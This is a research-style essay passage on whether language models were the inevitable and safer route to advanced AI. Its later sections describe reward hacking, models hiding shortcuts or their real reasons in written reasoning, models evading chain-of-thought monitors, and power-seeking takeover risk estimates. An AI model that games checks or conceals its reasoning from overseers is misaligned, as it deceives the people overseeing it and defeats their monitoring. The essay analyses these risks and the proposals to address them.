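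Neural networks of some sort were therefore likely to become the dominant approach to AI, and chance mostly affected when that happened. A different kind of program that kept improving with more computation across many kinds of task would be strong evidence against this view.

### The transformer and its rivals

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw information directly from the tokens before it. Older recurrent networks read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips, so it may have won a hardware lottery of its own.

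Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the transformer's advantage did not come only from hardware. They compared it with the LSTM, the leading recurrent design before 2017, and counted arithmetic operations instead of time, so that a poor fit with the chips did not count against the LSTM. The LSTM still needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017's notable models, but they extrapolated that figure from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters. Their comparison also leaves out later improvements to the LSTM.

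Newer recurrent designs have overcome much of this disadvantage. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduces a state-space model, a type of recurrent network that can train on many tokens in parallel. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points higher than a transformer on a set of language tests.

Merrill and colleagues tested a hybrid at a larger scale. They took an existing transformer, replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones and kept the training as similar as they could. The hybrid needed 49 percent fewer tokens to match the transformer's score on a broad multiple-choice exam, and 35 percent fewer to reach the same loss on web text. It was worse at programming and general questions at first, but better at both after further training.

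Its most striking result is on a test with very long texts, where the released hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9. But the two models had been adapted to long texts by different methods. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so less than half of the gain can clearly be attributed to the new layers.

Diffusion language models generate text in a different order from ordinary ones. The most common kind of diffusion model starts with masked tokens and fills in several at a time, in whatever order is easiest. Most diffusion models still use a transformer. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found that three types needed 14, 23 and 32 times as much training computation as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, the type that needed 23 times as much still did best on school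 mathematics, with 65.8 percent correct against 62.9 for the ordinary model. The difference was 38 questions out of 1,319, which could be due to chance.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models and found a smaller gap. Earlier studies scored diffusion models as if they filled in tokens in random order, which they never do in use. Correcting this reduced one model's compute disadvantage from 17.8 times to 12.8. Writing in blocks of 32 tokens, with a more efficient network, reduced it to 7.8, and blocks of four reduced it to 3.0. Part of that last improvement comes from the model becoming more like an ordinary language model, since writing in blocks of one token would be next-token prediction.

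These multiples sound larger than the differences in quality behind them. For a training budget of 10²⁰ operations, Wang and colleagues' fitted curves imply that an ordinary model typically gives the right token a probability of 9.3 percent, and the model with the 12.8-fold disadvantage gives it 6.2 percent. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that rate, developers using a less efficient variant would have reached the same loss only a few years later:

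| Variant | Extra computation needed | Years of growth to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, at 2017 scale | 77 times | 3.1 |
| LSTM, at 2023 scale | 352 times | 4.2 |
| Diffusion over the whole text | 12.8 times | 1.8 |
| Diffusion in blocks of four tokens | 3.0 times | 0.8 |

The real delay could have been longer, because poorer results would have attracted less investment and because LSTMs run inefficiently on graphics chips. It could also have been shorter, because researchers without transformers would have worked harder to improve recurrent networks.

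The transformer was therefore the most replaceable part of the route, although it arrived first with a large advantage. If hybrids lost their lead in the largest training runs, the transformer would look less replaceable than it does now.

Hardware still influences which rivals do well. *The Hyperscale Lottery* (Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues, 2026) shows that Mamba's designers changed it over three versions to suit the graphics chips in large data centres. Engineers had valued the first version for small devices that serve one user at a time. Geens and colleagues estimate that, on such a device, the main form of the third version responds 22 percent more slowly than the second when the model has 880 million parameters, and 48 percent more slowly when it has 15 million.

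### Text as the main training material

In the mid-2010s, leading laboratories put much of their effort into agents that learned by playing games. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had also trained on human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2019, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions after about 45,000 years of simulated play. But skill at one game was of little use for anything else.

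A small group at OpenAI was meanwhile training networks to predict text. In April 2017, two months before the transformer appeared, it reported that a recurrent network trained on Amazon reviews had learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, although nobody had trained it to. So interest in text prediction didn't depend on the transformer.

The laboratories' early preference for games shows that they could have pursued text later than they did. It is weaker evidence that they could have ignored text altogether, because they tried both routes and text gave much broader abilities. They moved away from games even though they led in that approach, much as Locomobile gave up steam while its steam cars were still selling well.

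The supply of text was another accident, because people had put it on the internet for other reasons. But books could have replaced much of it. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books. At 80,000 words each, they would contain about 10 trillion words, roughly twice what Merrill and colleagues used. Scanning them and getting permission would have been slow and expensive, so the internet probably brought language models forward by years.

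The smooth gains from scale that supporters of the language-model route often cite also occur without language. In Wang and colleagues' tests, each tenfold increase in computation reduced an ordinary model's loss by about 13 percent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds similarly regular gains in transformers that learn to predict random walks between connected points. Smooth gains are thus a reason to expect large networks to work well, but not to train them on text in particular.

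Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers large language models, which learn by predicting text, a dead end. He left Meta to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. His preferred method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), takes two views of the same thing, such as two photographs of a scene, and learns to predict its own internal description of one view from the other, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel or word.

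The latest results are promising but narrow. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text JEPA with 109 million parameters. Its internal representations matched those of image models better than any language model they tested, including one about 660 times larger. Training on paired views needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same match. This suggests that text prediction is an inefficient way to learn what words and pictures have in common, but it does not show that a JEPA could write a program or plan a project. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the theory but found that current models were still brittle.

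Sutton is also a critic, although many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sutton argued that these models rely on human knowledge in the form of text, and that systems learning from their own experience would eventually overtake them. In 2024, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn when training continues on new tasks, and that regularly resetting a few little-used units prevents this. The method would be useful in a system that never stops learning, but it is only one component of such a system.

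Text was always likely to be important training material, because it is cheap to collect and covers most of what people know. It is much less certain that predicting text had to be the main training task, since nobody has tested the alternatives on a comparable budget. If a system trained mainly on video or its own experience matched language models at a wide range of work, with similar computation, that would show that text prediction was not the only option. If well-funded attempts to build such a system kept failing, text prediction would look closer to inevitable.

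### From chatbots to agents

The widespread use of AI as agents was probably the hardest of the four outcomes to avoid. Laboratories wanted AI that could act long before they had language models, as their work on games shows. It is also easy to turn a chatbot into a basic agent, because a short program can pass the model's instructions to a web browser, return the results and ask for the next step. Many companies had a reason to try this, since customers will often pay more for finished work than for advice. If businesses returned for good to tools that only give advice, that would be evidence against this view.

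The order in which AI systems gained these abilities was less fixed. If the attempt to build advanced AI through games had succeeded first, AI might have learned to pursue goals before it learned much language, a difference that could matter for safety.

### Whether the field could still change course

AI would be locked in to language models if developers expected to lose more by leaving them than they would gain. Chips are the most obvious obstacle. Hooker describes capsule networks, a design for recognising images that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips made for standard neural networks. In 2020 Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around transformers could likewise hold back text diffusion.

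Diffusion is a doubtful example, however, because today's chips may help this rival to ordinary language models. An ordinary model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle when the chip serves only a few users. Wang and colleagues explain that diffusion in blocks can use this idle capacity, and they cite open models that write about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary ones with similar accuracy.

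The cost of a new chip is also small for the leading companies. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* puts Anthropic's cash at $134 billion. Even a chip that now cost ten times Hooker's upper figure would take only 0.6 percent of that. University groups and small companies cannot afford a new chip, so they are mostly limited to ideas that suit existing ones. LeCun's company has raised $1.03 billion, which is enough for serious experiments but far less than the leading laboratories can spend.

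Skills are harder to assess. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly keywords were distributed in 7.2 million computer science papers, on a scale from 0 (all equally common) to 1 (complete concentration). The figure was steady until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. The researchers worry that when a field converges on one approach, it uses up the variety of ideas needed to develop the next one.

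In the same study, 54 percent of researchers' moves between fields ended in AI. The net shift toward AI was smaller than this figure suggests, because the other 46 percent include moves out of AI. The study compares AI with the rest of computer science, so it offers little evidence of how many AI researchers could work on something other than language models.

Alexander thinks that laboratories could switch quickly but have no reason to while larger language models keep getting better, because no leading laboratory will risk its position on an unproven approach. If progress stopped, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories tried out proposals they already have, after which progress would resume. A new approach could also arrive before anyone needs it. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which gives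 something of that age an even chance of lasting nine more years and a 25 percent chance of ending within three. These odds are very rough because the rule depends only on a technology's age.

The spread of hybrids supports the claim that laboratories can switch quickly. In December 2024, researchers published the recurrent layer that Merrill and colleagues used, and in September 2025 Alibaba released a large model with a version of it. But the spread also shows that companies will change a design while scaling still works, if they can keep their data, chips and training methods. Even so, Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had not agreed on whether hybrids were worth the cost and risk.

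Replacing text prediction would be a much larger change, and "a few months" seems optimistic. Developers would need new training data and new ways to measure progress, and would have little experience of what goes wrong at large scale. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, although Alexander attributes most of that time to building up computing power that laboratories now have. As in Cowan's model, developers could learn how good a proposal was only by trying it, so they might go through several expensive failures before finding a replacement.

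The field's commitment to text prediction currently looks more like a reasonable preference for what works than lock-in to something worse. The case for lock-in would be much stronger if a rival approach clearly beat language models at equal cost in a large public test and the leading laboratories still had not adopted it two years later.

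## Whether language models are the safer route to advanced AI

Developers seem to have chosen language models because they worked best, but the variant that works best is not necessarily the safer one. The main fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the worst case, a very capable system would take control away from people to achieve those goals.

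### Safer than what

One alternative to language models is an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. It starts by acting at random and learns only from rewards, as DeepMind's MuZero did with board games and video games.

The other rival is what Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a future system that would use the brain's learning methods without copying its neurons. It would learn how the world works, estimate how good each plan is, and keep changing as it acted. Its goals would come from a reward function, which is code that scores what happens. Nobody has invented such a system yet, and agents trained from scratch have never come close to the range of abilities of today's language models.

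The answer also depends on whether we compare the routes at the same level of ability or on the same date. A language model could be safer than an equally capable agent trained on games, but the language-model route could still have increased the danger by reaching that level years earlier, when people were less prepared. Nobody knows how long the other routes would have taken, so both sides mostly compare systems of equal ability.

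### The case for language models

In 2016 researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. A language model would be less likely to misunderstand the task in this way, because it has read about races. It also learns what people mean by a promise or a theft before it can do much in the world. An agent trained on games might have learned these things only after it was powerful.

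Byrnes, a critic of the language-model route, explains why it has produced mostly well-behaved systems so far. In his account, predicting text turns observations directly into behaviour. If people write a certain word in a certain context, the model learns to write it too, without needing a reason to want to. By contrast, someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns where to get it, but joins the queue only if he wants some. A brain-like system would likewise treat human kindness as a fact about people that it might or might not find useful. A language model copies the kindness, and its kind behaviour is seldom part of a plot because kind behaviour in ordinary text seldom is.

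Byrnes uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from this copying. In the example, an untrained network has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Text prediction raises the chance to 0.1 percent, training on human preferences raises it to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning raises it to 30 percent. Text prediction then accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, though Byrnes puts it at 99 percent. On this view, later training mostly selects among things the model could already do.

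Developers can also give a language model its task in words. In 2017 researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down, which raised the underside without stacking the bricks. The instruction "Put the red brick on the blue one" is easier to write than a formula that rules out every such shortcut.

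A language model's visible reasoning, which an agent like MuZero doesn't produce, could help people notice when something has still gone wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a unique opportunity for safety, because overseers can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts, but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and answers.

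### An early estimate of the benefit

In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried to estimate how much all this reduces the risk. They considered "language agents", programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their beliefs, goals and plans in a file of ordinary sentences. In one experiment, such agents were placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent decided to run in a local election and spent the day asking the others for votes.

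Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from four probabilities that Joseph Carlsmith had published in 2021. Each assumes that someone builds artificial general intelligence and that the statements above it are true. They then worked through two examples of how language agents might change them:

| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability | 40% | 4% | 20% |
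| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **10%** | **0.05%** | **1.9%** |

They concluded that language agents should reduce estimates of the risk by about a factor of ten. That figure is a judgement that falls between their two examples, in which the large reductions lower the risk about 200-fold and the modest ones about fivefold.

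The reductions also all assume that the sentences in the file govern what the agent does. If they don't, the agent is harder to make safe, more likely to seek power and harder to catch, all at once. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the assumption is false, and that the risk then stays at 10 percent. Even with the large reductions, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1 percent, the same tenfold reduction they claimed. If the chance is one in two, the risk is about 5 percent, and language agents have only halved it.

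Developments since 2023 have weakened Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's premises. They argued that the model underlying an agent could not easily work towards hidden goals, because it was not told that its words were driving an agent and its parameters did not change while the agent ran. Developers now train models directly to act as agents, so a model can learn a great deal about its role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also thought that stating a goal in plain English would avoid the problem of badly designed rewards. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks brings reward functions back, and a model can learn to satisfy the checking program without doing the task.

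They partly foresaw this. They warned that money would move to agents trained by reinforcement learning if those agents performed better than language agents. They suggested leaving the language model at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and improving its memory and tools instead. Companies have improved the model as well as its memory and tools, and they have trained the model itself with reinforcement learning.

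### What reinforcement learning wears away

Byrnes describes the change in three stages. A model that has only learned to predict text behaves well in some situations and is grumpy or incoherent in others. Training on human preferences then removes most of the visible bad behaviour, but this training cannot distinguish a model that is reliably kind from one that is kind only until it has a chance not to be, because both give the same answers. Finally, reinforcement learning on difficult tasks rewards success however the model achieves it, which can favour lying and cheating.

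This can happen quickly even if training only selects among behaviours the model already has. Suppose 1 percent of a model's attempts at a task are cheats. A flawed checking program accepts 90 percent of the cheats but only 10 percent of the honest attempts, because the task is hard. If each round of training weights each kind of attempt by how often it is accepted, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts rises ninefold per round. Cheating grows to 8 percent of attempts after one round, 45 percent after two and 88 percent after three. The fact that text prediction supplies 95 percent of a model's ability is therefore of limited comfort, since the remaining 5 percent can determine how the model uses the rest.

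By the same arithmetic, if better checking meant that the program accepted only 5 percent of the cheats, the ratio would halve with each round. Byrnes accepts that developers can improve what he calls the "exchange rate" between competence and good behaviour, but doubts that they can increase competence without losing any good behaviour.

A second criticism is that capable language models proved easy to turn into agents, and companies soon did so. One early hope was that people would use the models purely as advisers, since a model that only predicts text has no obvious reason to pursue goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it might be safer not to build agents at all, but argued that if people were going to build them anyway, language agents were the safest kind to invest in.

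Byrnes's most important objection is that the language-model route may end in a different kind of system. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicted that language models would not scale to superintelligence. If they do, he expects developers to get them there by relying much more on reinforcement learning and by letting models learn continuously from their work, which would remove the reasons current models are mostly benign. Very capable language models might also invent brain-like systems themselves.

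Continuous learning would also make supervision harder. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker AI supervising it could not judge one decision in isolation, because each depends on everything the stronger AI has learned. The supervisor would have to redo most of the project.

Byrnes's doubt about how far language models can go looks weaker than it did in 2025. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that language models can now carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and has a stake in the claim, but it is hard to dispute. However, the claim doesn't address the objection that this route loses its safety advantages as it succeeds. That objection would be more serious if language models can lead all the way to advanced AI.

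The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the two kinds of system are less separate than Byrnes suggests. Greenblatt expects that if something like MuZero returned, developers would probably use language models as a component of it and the change would be gradual. He thinks many safety techniques would carry over, including training on human preferences and methods for studying a network's internal activity. If so, the language-model route has another advantage, because researchers can study each dangerous ingredient as developers add it. The moment when developers first combined all the ingredients would still be risky.

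### How much visible reasoning reveals

Visible reasoning is the safety advantage with the most evidence, but much of the recent evidence is discouraging. One problem is that a model may leave out its real reason for an answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discussed a 2023 study in which a hint in the question led models to a wrong answer, which they then justified without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and were not very worried. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised the same doubt about later models trained to reason at length.

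Training can also teach a model to mention less of what it does in its written reasoning. In one small run, which did not contribute to any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed the episode, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 percent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

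If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, while open ones had fallen by only about a tenth. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though cheating had increased.

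In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning, that reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. The loss was therefore avoidable and cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning in general. But it shows that developers can damage visible reasoning without meaning to.

Better models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and this problem is harder to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models did better without visible reasoning when the original text-prediction model had lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. (A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought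 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

Models may still write out their reasoning, since it helps them with harder problems. But as text prediction improves, they can form a wider range of plans without writing anything. OpenAI calls what a model can do without written reasoning an imperfect proxy for how easy it is to monitor, but expects monitoring through visible reasoning to get harder.

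The finding also complicates Byrnes's argument that text prediction is the safe part of training and reinforcement learning the dangerous part. Pachocki recalls that a 2023 reinforcement learning project first convinced OpenAI it could scale up models that form their own chains of reasoning. A developer who wants a more capable model can improve its text prediction, which lets it do more without writing out its reasoning, or add reinforcement learning, which gives it more practice at succeeding by any means available. Either choice reduces safety somewhat, and it isn't clear which reduces it more.

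Evidence on whether models can control what they write in their reasoning has also become less reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that further training after text prediction quickly made them worse. This was reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot hide anything in it. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. These findings need not conflict, since they may come from different models and kinds of training. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

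The effect of a network's design is more mixed. A looped model passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it does more computation without writing it down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a small looped model on questions where a known factor decided the answer, and prompted it to conceal that factor. On logic questions, its written reasoning openly used the factor 77.9 percent of the time with four loops and 41.8 percent with eight. The rate also fell in science and engineering, but in some other subjects it changed little or followed a different pattern. Looped models were not much harder to monitor than ordinary ones of the same size or depth.

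This matters beyond small models, because draganover cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki, a co-author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

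The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

Some of this loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training substantially restored the usefulness of visible reasoning in models that had lost it. Overseers may also have other ways to tell what a model is doing. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason in internal numbers, testing whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint. The type of task and how much of the model's internal activity the monitor could see mattered more to the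 monitor's success than whether the model reasoned in words.

A monitor with access to a model's internal activity can examine it directly or translate it into text. Such methods would be especially valuable if they kept working as visible reasoning declined, but Ferreira and colleagues consider it unclear how far the methods preserve an overseer's ability to catch misbehaviour.

### Which advantages are likely to last

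The most durable advantage of language models is that they understand human concepts and instructions. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to remove this understanding, because a model that misunderstands its task will usually fail. But a model can understand what people want without wanting it too. A brain-like system could also learn what people value by reading the internet, and Byrnes fears that it would use this knowledge to manipulate them. Language models differ in that they acquired this understanding early, while they were still weak enough for people to study and correct.

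Language models' tendency to copy decent human behaviour was strongest in the early stage, when training was almost entirely text prediction. It will probably matter less as developers add reinforcement learning, unless they get much better at checking how models succeed. Visible reasoning is also partly a feature of the early stage, because it reveals the most when a model can't do a task without it. Even so, a partial view of an agent's reasoning is better than none, and an agent like MuZero would offer none.

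The rivals might have had advantages of their own. Byrnes thinks the designers of a brain-like system would write its basic drives directly, in code that people could read. Compassion seems to be built into human brains, so a reward function that produces it may be possible. But nobody knows how to write one, and Byrnes expects most attempts to produce a ruthless system.

On present evidence, language models are probably safer than an equally capable agent trained from scratch would have been. This judgement applies to systems like today's, and it gets weaker as reinforcement learning contributes more to them. It also relies on comparing systems in daily use with rivals that nobody has built at comparable strength. The same problem affects comparisons with the reactors that governments abandoned in the 1960s. The boat in the lagoon is a poor guide to what a powerful agent of its kind would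 have done, and any serious faults or strengths of brain-like systems are still unknown.

Developers could test part of the argument without building either rival. They could train two language models to equal ability, one relying more on text prediction and the other more on reinforcement learning, then measure how often each cheats and how much each can plan without writing anything down. If the second model cheated no more than the first, Byrnes's claim that reinforcement learning erodes good behaviour would look much weaker.

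## Whether the form of AI can still be steered

Reinforcement learning may be weakening the safety advantages of language models, but developers could still change how they use it or build a different kind of system. Proposals range from a system with no goals of its own to ordinary language models whose reasoning people can still read. How much a proposal could achieve depends partly on how much it lowers performance and on whether outsiders could check that a company had adopted it.

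### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not try to bring anything about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea under the name Scientist AI. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

A language model learns to continue a sentence such as "the bridge is safe". From the same training text, LawZero's software would instead record that a certain newspaper wrote this on a certain date. Only measurements, finished computations and proofs would count as observed facts. A network then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given all these records. The newspaper may have written that the bridge is safe because it is, but the network has to weigh that explanation against others. Because the network learns to explain what people write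 instead of imitating it, it should not pick up their goals. Ordinary code then withholds any answer that the network estimates would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, a property the paper calls consequence invariance. The network may predict that a gloomy forecast would start a bank run, but its training doesn't favor answers that would cause or prevent one. Consequence invariance rules out most of the reinforcement learning that turns language models into agents.

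Their main result is that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all predictors with about the same training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. Nobody has measured R or C, but if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The argument that R is tiny assumes that a serious plot would require many independent mistakes. If a plot took 20 steps and the system wrongly approved each one 10 percent of the time, independently, it would approve all 20 only once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a system whose training data contained nothing about a new kind of danger could wrongly approve all 20 steps for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by missing data from their guarantee, along with deliberate misuse and any agent that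 people build on top of the predictor. They specify what the software that labels the training text must achieve, but do not supply a finished method.

Scientist AI is therefore still a mathematical argument and a research programme. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first serve as a guardrail that monitors other companies' agents and blocks actions that seem too risky.

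LawZero's funding has grown quickly. It had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing in Canada. The full amount would be roughly a fifth of what Yann LeCun's company raised in March, when it was less than three months old (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

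LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of predictions, but many customers want finished work. A guardrail would let them keep their agents, but it would raise some false alarms. If it wrongly blocked one harmless action in 1,000, it would interrupt 39 percent of jobs that take an agent 500 actions. Customers would have to put up with these interruptions and pay to run the guardrail as well as the agent.

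An outsider could test a guardrail by giving it harmful actions and counting how many it stopped. Consequence invariance would be much harder to check, because even choosing between two versions of the predictor by how well they did after release would break it. An inspector would therefore need records of the whole training process, including how staff made decisions.

### Many narrow services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another way to do without a single powerful agent. He argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a large collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Someone planning a bridge might use one service to propose designs, another to look for faults and another to estimate costs, then choose between the results.

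The proposal does not seem to have attracted a large programme of its own, but the industry has built part of it. Today's AI products divide work among search engines, databases and helper models, much as Drexler proposed. However, one general model usually directs the work, and the helpers are often copies of it, so these products lack the narrowness that was supposed to make the division of labour safe.

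When work is divided among very narrow services, information gets lost between them. If a job passes through ten services and each handover succeeds 97 percent of the time, only 74 percent of jobs come out right. Businesses that buy the services would pay for the failures, so they have a reason to prefer one model that handles the whole job.

An auditor could check some of this easily. Ordinary code passes the work from one service to the next, so it can keep a readable log and limit what each service may do. Confirming that a service is narrow is harder, because a general model with narrow instructions looks the same as a narrow one until someone asks it to do something else.

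### Mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, describes systems that act only when there is a proof of safety or a calculated limit on the risk. Such a system needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks proposed actions against both. For an electricity grid, the model would describe how power flows, and the safety statement might be that no line exceeds its limit. The AI would propose a change, and the verifier would allow it only after proving that every line would stay within its limit.

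Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency budgeted £59 million for a programme based on this idea. The idea has precedents in ordinary software. By 2009, engineers had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, though seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI can now write many such proofs, so they are taking less human work.

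Defining what counts as safe is the harder part. Engineers can write down the limit of a power line, but nobody can write "do no harm" as a formula. Such guarantees are therefore much more realistic for grids, chips and software than for a general assistant, and no developer has offered one for a general-purpose model. The operator also has to give up any safe action that the verifier cannot prove safe.

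These designs would be the easiest for an outsider to check. Finding a proof can take months, but a small program can confirm it quickly, so the outsider does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof. The outsider would still have to judge whether the model of the world was accurate and whether the operator was running the system that the proof describes.

### Readable reasoning

The smallest proposal is to keep language models and try to preserve their readable reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues explain why this reasoning is informative. In a transformer, information passes upwards from layer to layer and can return to the lower layers only through the words the model writes. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text, which people can usually read because the model learned from human writing. On easier tasks, a model tends to write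 its reasoning down but does not need to. Looped models are a concern because information can return to their lower layers without being written as text.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results when they release the model, and consider them when deciding what to train or release. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training, or reject a new network design that made reasoning harder to monitor. But Korbak and colleagues do not want an unconditional promise to keep reasoning readable, because training it directly might sometimes improve a model's behaviour enough to justify the loss of visibility. They also make no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. If users saw embarrassing passages, developers could face pressure to make the reasoning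 look safe, which would make it less informative.

Korbak's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, writing as individuals. The proposal needs little money, and OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have since published the kind of measurements it calls for. Those measurements suggest that monitoring is getting harder, so companies have been more willing to take measurements than to accept the restraint the proposal also calls for.

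A company that held back alone could fall behind its rivals. If a design with hidden reasoning reached the same results with two-thirds of the computation, a developer who refused it would need 1.5 times as much computation as developers who adopted it. If computation grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as in the estimate behind the earlier comparison of network designs, that is a delay of about three and a half months. A leading laboratory might accept such a delay if its competitors did too, but probably not otherwise.

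Outsiders could check compliance fairly cheaply. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having another capable model score samples of a model's reasoning for how legible they are and how much of the reasoning behind the answer they contain. The inspector would need the original reasoning, but companies often show users only a summary. High scores would not rule out planning that the model doesn't write down, so the inspector should also test what the model can do with its written reasoning turned off.

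### What rules and agreements cover

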